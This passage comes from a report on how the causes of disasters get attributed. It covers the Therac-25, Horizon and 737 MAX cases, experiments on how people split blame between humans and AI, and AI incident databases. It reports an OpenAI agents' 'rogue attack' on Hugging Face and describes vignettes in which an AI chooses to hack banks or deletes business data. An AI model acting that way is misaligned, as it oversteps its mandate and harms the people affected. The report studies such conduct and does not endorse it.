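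An unclear answer was probably politically convenient. Israel and South Africa were the main suspects. President Jimmy Carter had overseen the signing of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and Burr and Cohen argue that a confirmed Israeli test could have undone the treaty. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Ruina report a "whitewash". There is no proof that politics changed the panel's conclusion, but the White House had limited the panel to technical questions. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb, but no sanctions followed.

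### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The outside world learned of it two days later, when radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. Staff there first suspected a leak in their own reactor. Swedish officials used the wind direction and the mix of radioactive particles to trace the source to the Soviet Union, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

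Governments adopted two treaties in September 1986, only five months after the Chernobyl explosion. One requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them, and the other covers emergency assistance. Radiation had crossed many borders, but governments also had the IAEA, which did not exist at the time of Hiroshima. It already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member.

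The cause of the Chernobyl explosion took longer to establish than its location. In August 1986, Soviet officials blamed the plant's operators for breaking the rules, and the IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this. In 1992, the advisers revised their view and put much more weight on the reactor's design. Under some conditions, the control rods that operators inserted to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power.

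### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Only 11 machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada. At least three of the six patients died from their injuries or resulting complications.

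The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia. On June 3, 1985, she felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician he had burned her. He replied that this was impossible. Her doctor at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction. A normal dose was about 200 rads, and the hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, engineers told him it could not.

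Investigators at other hospitals also looked for causes outside the software. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch assembly and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. Staff learned that she slept with a heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that the machine could not have caused the burns and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

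On March 21, 1986, a man receiving radiation treatment in Tyler, Texas, felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. The machine had stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and its display indicated that he had received far too little radiation. The operator, who could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, pressed a key to continue. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical fault. Independent engineers found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7.

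Four days later the same operator saw the same message and heard another patient moaning for help. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and asked her to repeat exactly what she had done. They eventually found that the overdose happened only when she corrected an entry quickly. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the correction had to be fast.

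The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam about 100 times stronger, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. If she made the correction during the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings. No other part of the program checked that the two matched.

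An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error, but separate electrical circuits stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago the error only blew fuses, mostly when new students were learning to use the machine. A physicist there recognized the cause only after he heard about the accidents in Tyler.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose at Yakima, and in February American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL later added hardware safeguards. At the time of the accidents, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a government study finding that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals.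 Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

A burn on this scale is a signature harm, meaning one so rare that a few cases seen together should point to a common cause. But for months each hospital knew only about its own patient. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the faults and forced the manufacturer to respond. They also warn against blaming a single coding error, because AECL had removed hardware protections and left the software out of its safety analysis.

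### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, Britain's government-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the people who run local branches, generally had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. Faults in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist. At one branch in 2015, the screen froze during a transfer of £8,000, the user pressed the key again several times, and the system recorded the transfer four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000.

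The Post Office usually blamed Horizon shortfalls on theft, false accounting or carelessness. According to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, and many others used their savings to cover the supposed losses. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that more than 1,000 people were prosecuted and more than 10,000 were seeking redress. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports a public inquiry's finding that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and more than 13 may have killed themselves.

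Each subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts, and many recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office controlled access to Horizon's records, investigated the losses and brought many of the prosecutions itself. From 2000, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and defendants rarely had the records they needed to provide that evidence.

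Outsiders exposed the failure over ten years. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and an action group formed that September. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight but dismissed them in 2015. It then spent more than £100 million fighting a lawsuit, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The action group's founder, Alan Bates, and 554 others brought the case. In December 2019 a High Court judge rejected the Post Office's earlier denials, ruling that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely.

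The attribution lag was about 20 years if it ends with the court's ruling, but much shorter for insiders. A senior Fujitsu executive told the inquiry in 2024 that the company had known about bugs from an early stage.

The government set up the inquiry in 2020, and the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the other victims were still waiting in January 2024, when the television channel ITV broadcast a drama about Bates and his colleagues. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the public fervor that followed. Within five months, Parliament passed a law that canceled hundreds of convictions at once. The drama contained little evidence that the court had not already heard, but it made the failure legible to millions of people who would never read a judgment about accounting software.

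The inquiry has been thorough, with 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. Compensation has been slow. In 2026 a parliamentary committee was still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year, and Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute.

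### How air crashes became explainable

Aviation investigators had to learn their methods too. On January 10, 1954, a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified the other Comets to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

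While the Royal Navy was raising wreckage from the sea near Elba, engineers in Farnborough, England, put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. In June the metal tore open at the corner of a window. The repeated pressure changes had weakened it, and the wreckage showed the same kind of damage.

David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the Comet problem, thought a cockpit recording would have helped. He built a device that stored voices and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials showed little interest at first, and pilots feared that their employers would use it to spy on them. In 1960 an airliner crashed off Queensland, killing 29 people, and investigators never established why. The official inquiry recommended recorders, and Australia then made them compulsory.

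A modern airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both sit in cases that can survive fire and deep water. The recorders are useful only if investigators can find them. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people aboard, and searchers found only scattered debris. In 2018 investigators reported that they could not determine the cause.

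The usefulness of recorders also depends on rules about who must cooperate with an investigation. The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the country where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry. Standards adopted under it in 1951 now give a role to the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered. Under these standards, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, which gives pilots and airlines less reason to hide mistakes. Because a few manufacturers build most airliners and regulators know who operates each one, investigators who find a fault in one aircraft can warn every operator of the same model.

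### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even this system did not stop a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX from causing two crashes. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' manual did not explain the software.

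On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The same aircraft had the same problem the previous evening, but an extra pilot in the cockpit helped that crew switch off the motor that was moving the nose, and they landed safely. Their written report on this near miss left out details that might have warned the mechanics and the next crew.

Divers recovered the flight data recorder within three days. The data showed the pilots struggling against more than 20 automatic nose-down commands. Within two weeks Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, so the attribution lag was short. But Boeing maintained that an existing emergency procedure could handle the problem, and it emphasized maintenance and the crew's actions in its public statement on the investigators' first report.

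In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency believed a reminder to pilots would control the risk while Boeing worked on new software, so it let the aircraft keep flying. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people.

China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite tracking and a part from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had ended in similar ways. The MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the certification of new aircraft and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud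 the FAA.

The recorders showed what the software and the pilots did, but investigators still disagreed about how much each had contributed. The Ethiopian final report, published in 2022, concentrated on MCAS, and American and French investigators objected that it included too little about how the pilots had responded.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists each case's attribution lag, from shortest to longest. For the Comet, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, the lag starts at the first accident listed above.

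| Case | Attribution lag | What settled the cause | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Less than a day | Truman's announcement | IAEA after 12 years, Non-Proliferation Treaty after 23 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 2 days for the source, 6 years for a fuller account of the cause | Swedish radiation alarms, later a review of the reactor's design | Two treaties within 5 months |
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | About 2 weeks | Flight data recorder | Grounding after 4½ months and a second crash, new US law after 2 years |
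| Lucky Dragon, 1954 | About 2 weeks | Ash samples | Partial test ban after 9 years |
| Soviet test, 1949 | About 3 weeks | Air and rainwater samples | US military buildup |
| Comet, 1954 | About 5 months | Wreckage and a tank test | Design changes |
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | About 10 months | A hospital physicist, after a repeat accident | Hardware safeguards, reporting duty for hospitals in 1990 |
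| Horizon, from 1999 | About 20 years | A lawsuit by subpostmasters | Public inquiry, mass cancellation of convictions, compensation still unfinished in 2026 |
| Vela flash, 1979 | Never officially settled | Nothing yet | No sanctions |

Recognizing a disaster quickly did not guarantee a quick response. What had happened at Hiroshima and Chernobyl was clear within days, but Chernobyl was the only one of the two for which governments had both an institution that could draft a treaty and a remedy that the main powers would accept. This fits Kingdon's view that a solution usually has to exist before a policy window opens.

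Repeat accidents mattered more than the quality of the first explanation. Another Comet broke up 16 days after the aircraft returned to service, and the Tyler machine burned another patient four days after it was put back into use. The 737 MAX stayed in service between its two crashes. In each case the people in charge had some evidence of danger but trusted a partial fix or a test that had found nothing, until another accident killed someone.

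The shorter lags usually depended on physical evidence that the responsible organization could not control, such as ash on a fishing boat or dust over the Pacific. In the Horizon case, the evidence was inside the system, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled access to it. AI failures are likely to resemble Horizon in this respect when the developer holds the only transcript.

Nine cases are too few to establish how often any of this happens. Like the political scientists' studies, they also leave out failures that nobody recognized, so the typical lag is probably longer than the table suggests. The first Yakima overdose nearly went unrecognized too. The hospital had closed the matter as "cause unknown", and staff reopened it in February 1987 only because the same machine had injured a second patient.

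## Experiments and surveys on blame

The Post Office blamed subpostmasters for Horizon's errors, and Boeing emphasized the crew's actions after the first 737 MAX crash. Both organizations had money and reputation at stake. Psychologists have tested how people with nothing at stake divide blame between a person and a machine, usually by asking them to read a vignette (a short invented story) and rate how much each is to blame.

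### When a driver and a car both err

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018 preprint, 2020 journal version), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars that hit and killed a pedestrian. Each shared car had a main driver and a backup who could override them, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver was steering safely until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants rated how far each driver was to blame and had caused the death. The researchers combined the blame and causation ratings, and for machine drivers they also combined ratings of the car and of the company behind it.

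When only the backup erred, participants blamed it heavily whether it was human or machine. When both drivers erred, they blamed the human more. In the first study, with 786 participants, blame ratings were about 17 points higher for a human main driver than for a machine in the same role. In the second, with 382 participants, the gap was about 13 points.

Machines also received less blame when paired with a human. A machine main driver's blame rating averaged 57 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, for the same mistake. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. In a third study, 586 people read about drivers who had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the gap in blame between humans and machines shrank to a statistically insignificant 2 points. People may blame machines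 less than humans for plain mistakes but not for hard choices.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient toward the makers of faulty systems and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. They cite a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in which neither the driver nor the car's Autopilot software braked for a truck. A rumor soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though no evidence supported it. The researchers take this reaction as a sign that their findings hold outside the laboratory, but it is only one crash, which they also use to motivate the study.

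*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names a broader version of this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's definition, as EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in industry, presents it, covers both accidental and deliberate shifts of blame. Memex's *This morning's Observer column* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian.

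Elish relies on case studies of famous accidents and their news coverage. Case studies can show how an operator comes to be blamed, but not how often this happens, because an accident in which everyone blamed the manufacturer would not be used to illustrate the idea. The car experiments support one part of her claim, since humans got more blame than machines for a shared failure. They offer little support for the idea that people blame a faultless human for a mistake the machine made alone. In the first study, when a machine wrongly swerved, its estimated blame score was about 82, while that of a human driver who had done nothing wrong was about 20.

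### When an AI agent commits a crime

An AI agent can choose how to carry out a request, unlike a car's backup driver, whose job is narrow. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how much that freedom affects people's causal judgments. They recruited British and American participants online for five studies, all about a bank hack in which a person and an AI system both played a part. Participants rated the person and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

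In the second study, 52 to 56 people read each of three versions. The effect size in the last column (*d*) is the average gap between the two blame ratings divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
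| Make money (the AI chose hacking) | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal and the method) | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

People blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no further detectable difference. An earlier study of 50 people, which tested only the version where the AI chose the method but not the goal, found a similar result.

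Despite the AI's high ratings, a human received more blame than an AI for the same act. In the third study, with 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions. When it told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks, the person's blame rating averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI in the same position.

The fourth study, with 159 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, a user ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 78 and the AI's at about 49. In the other version, the user asked only for money and the developer had skipped the tests, and the developer and the AI received similar ratings. Adding the developer barely changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, even though participants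 did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. In the second version, the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which might have been expected to raise the user's ratings.

The description of the software also affected how much people blamed the user. In the fifth study, with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. A more technically detailed account of an incident might therefore make the user look less responsible, even though the user's conduct is the same.

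After the July attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reported ethicists' warnings that companies might dodge accountability by blaming "rogue" algorithms. The fourth study is somewhat reassuring because participants held a careless developer responsible even when the AI itself had chosen the crime. But they knew from the story that the developer had been careless, whereas in a real case the developer may be the only one who knows which tests it skipped.

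### When the AI cannot be at fault

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors who blame one must shift that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data. They first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offered it).

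About 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One assigned 65% of the fault to the AI that had deleted the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Other jurors thought the AI could do only what its deployer allowed.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical answers for the leaked manuscript, but their second answers differed:

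| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which raised the victim's from 10% to about 12% (10/85). Participant C raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and cut the deployer's. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced the award by the victim's share of fault, participant C's second answer would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000. Some American states bar all compensation for a victim who is even slightly at fault.

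How often blame "leaked" to the victim or user depends on the standard. If the deployer should have absorbed the AI's entire share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 cases (73%). If it is acceptable for the remaining parties' shares to grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is safer because the higher one depends on a legal question that courts have not settled. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some participants may have changed their minds between answers, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

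Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. People who saw more of these abilities in AI blamed it only slightly more, if at all. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, both compatible with zero. However, Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI system increased blame for the AI and reduced the human's accountability.

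Neither of Nguyen and colleagues' correlations tests human-like wording. To test it directly, researchers could tell half the participants that an assistant "decided" to delete the files and the other half that a program deleted them, keeping everything else the same.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some researchers find that people blame machines less than humans, and others find the reverse. Carro and Lagnado list studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers. They also list a health care study in which blame was about equal, and an agriculture study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

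The studies disagree partly because their scenarios differ in who did something wrong. When both parties err, as in the shared car or when a user orders an AI to hack a bank, people tend to blame the human more. They tend to blame the machine more when only the machine errs or when it chooses a crime that nobody requested. A study's main finding that people "blame AI" or "blame the human" may therefore reflect the scenario it used.

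How a study measures blame also affects what its results can show. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, so participants could blame everyone heavily. Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide a fixed total, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less, and only a quarter of the allocations gave the AI any blame. Awad and colleagues' ratings of a machine driver include its manufacturer, so they cannot show whether people were lenient toward the software or the company.

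These differences do not explain everything. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested, but the role swap in the bank story suggested the opposite. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a car crash is an accident while a bank hack is deliberate, and people expect more self-restraint from a human who is tempted to commit a crime.

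In all of these vignettes, participants are told what the AI did, what the user requested and, in some cases, which tests the developer skipped. Establishing such facts is the hardest part of attribution, and officials investigating the Minab school strike had to do it from incomplete records. Online participants also judge alone and have nothing to lose, whereas jurors hear from lawyers and argue with each other, and a minister has to consider voters and the companies a new rule would affect. Journalists influence blame before jurors or ministers do, by choosing whom to mention. Participants blamed the user less when a vignette mentioned a developer, which suggests that this choice could matter a great deal, but only a study of actual coverage could show whether it does.

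### American opinion after July 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI many times in the ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, but most of the published questions were about AI in general. The closest thing to a measure of awareness of the attack comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% said they had followed news that big AI firms wanted a slowdown and more oversight. People could have followed that story without hearing about the attack.

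Surveys about the source of AI danger give a rough idea of whom people would blame for harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18. Most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 52% were more concerned about human misuse and 33% about AI causing harm on its own. Both surveys asked about future harm, so they do not show whom people blamed for the July attack. Someone who mainly fears human misuse could still hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did.

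By October, concern about attacks like the one in July was widespread. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Without earlier answers to the same questions, neither result shows that the incidents changed people's views.

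Answers to repeated questions are more informative, and they changed little. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the figure in March, when Quinnipiac University Poll reported that views were already souring. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a change of nearly four points. The August poll also came after the attack, so the comparison would miss any immediate reaction to it.

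The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Job losses, data centers and many other developments during that period may have contributed to the rise.

Support for regulation was high, but its level depended on the question. In August, Rutgers asked whether people favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict regulation while 25% chose minimal. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. The 27-point gap is more likely to reflect the different questions than a change in opinion within about a month, because "independent safety standards"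 sound milder than strict regulation and Quinnipiac did not ask people to weigh them against a competing approach.

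## Incident databases and population statistics

Surveys measure how much people worry about harm from AI, but they can't show how often that harm happens. To find out, researchers mainly collect reports of individual cases or look for changes in population statistics such as deaths and employment.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news coverage, which members of the public can submit. Booth explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that it combines several reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated", so an entry does not mean anyone has established the cause. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By mid-November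 2026 the highest incident number on its home page was 1828, though the numbering is not an exact count.

The OECD's monitor works on a larger scale and leaves most of the judgment to software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". It passes on those that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
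2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately. If the articles mostly disagree with the event's label, the label changes.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

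The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 14,857 incidents and hazards in mid-May 2026 to about 17,629 in mid-September, an average increase of roughly 22 a day.

The total is ten times the AI Incident Database's highest number partly because the monitor counts different things. On September 12 it logged two hazards for what looks like one piece of news, the call by AI executives to slow down development, and neither entry involved a system failure. Duplicates are likely because the software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may start a new entry. The monitor can also record harm on very weak evidence. One OECD entry reported a claim that an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had replaced most of a software development team. The entry classed this as an incident while noting that the information was "unverified and anonymous".

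### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. It would have risen just as much if the number of real incidents had stayed constant and journalists had covered 55% more of them. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He also said all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

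The database can also undercount failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses it to estimate insurance risks, notes that individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that this underreporting is probably much larger than the inflation caused by public attention.

Press coverage misrepresents accident trends even in aviation, which has far better records than AI. Someone counting headlines between 1996 and 2017 could have concluded that flying was getting more dangerous. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research by van der Meer and colleagues showing that accidents became less frequent over that period while news attention per fatal accident rose.

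Editors' choices also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incident IDs that the database added from May through July 2026, including one for a wrongful arrest in 2021. At least 15 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backward through older stories. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

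*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the path into a public database to a funnel. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The first two stages are the same as in the five-step chain from failure to government response. The cases most likely to get through are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. If half the cases passed each of the six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

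These losses vary across companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, cautions that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organizations. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a fake video promotes a scam on Facebook, reporters can name Facebook, but they usually can't tell which tool made the video.

Dividing the count by a measure of activity would help, but the choice of measure matters. According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, and OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) describes the rate as stable. News about AI also includes product launches, share prices and political speeches, so a busy year for announcements would lower the share even if more people were getting hurt. It would be better to compare incidents with how much people use AI,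 but companies hold most of that information.

Counting only serious incidents would reduce the noise if reviewers could agree on which incidents are serious. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of ten incidents from the same reports. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the reports often leave out details that reviewers need to judge severity.

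### A study of incidents involving children

The most detailed recent study of these databases covers harm to people under 18. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public collection), and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two members of the team classified each incident by the harm to the child, the wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved.

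Harm to children's dignity or identity was the largest category, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualized depictions. Psychological harm came next with 409, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The failures fell into four groups:

| Failure most directly involved | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organizations designed, deployed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
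| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Errors by the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model on its own cannot anticipate most documented ways that children come to harm. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nude images. The app did what its users wanted, and the girls in the pictures had never used it.

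The shares depend heavily on the rule that each incident is assigned one main failure. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, and another reader could reasonably have called that the main failure. The two coders independently judged 150 incidents, and their agreement about failures scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

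The study shows which failures and harms reporters describe together, but the team did not test whether one caused the other and makes no causal claims. They also did not record which company made or deployed each system, so the results cannot show who was responsible.

The ranking of harms is uncertain because some harms are more likely to be reported than others. A parent can take a fake nude image to the police, but emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and may never produce an event that anyone reports. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn that sexualized images may top the list because they are easier to notice. Collecting more news stories wouldn't correct such a bias.

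### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Drug regulators have long had to deal with both kinds of harm. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, often with hands or feet growing almost directly from the body. Most doctors had never seen such a case. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked the malformations to the drug. The German manufacturer withdrew it that November, within two weeks of hearing from Lenz.

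Even this signature harm took four years to trace. Doctors had to see several cases, realize that other doctors were seeing similar ones, and ask the mothers what they had taken.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, caused heart attacks. Hundreds of thousands of Americans have a heart attack every year, and many people who took Vioxx for arthritis were at an age when heart attacks are common. A cardiologist treating one of these patients for a heart attack had no reason to suspect the pill. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it.

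A later trial ruled out that explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Among roughly 1,300 people in each group, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is far more people than thalidomide harmed, but over five years those cases would have increased the country's heart attacks by only 2 or 3 percent.

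### How large a diffuse harm must be to show

A short formula gives the size of an excess compared with random variation:

z ≈ δ√(Np)

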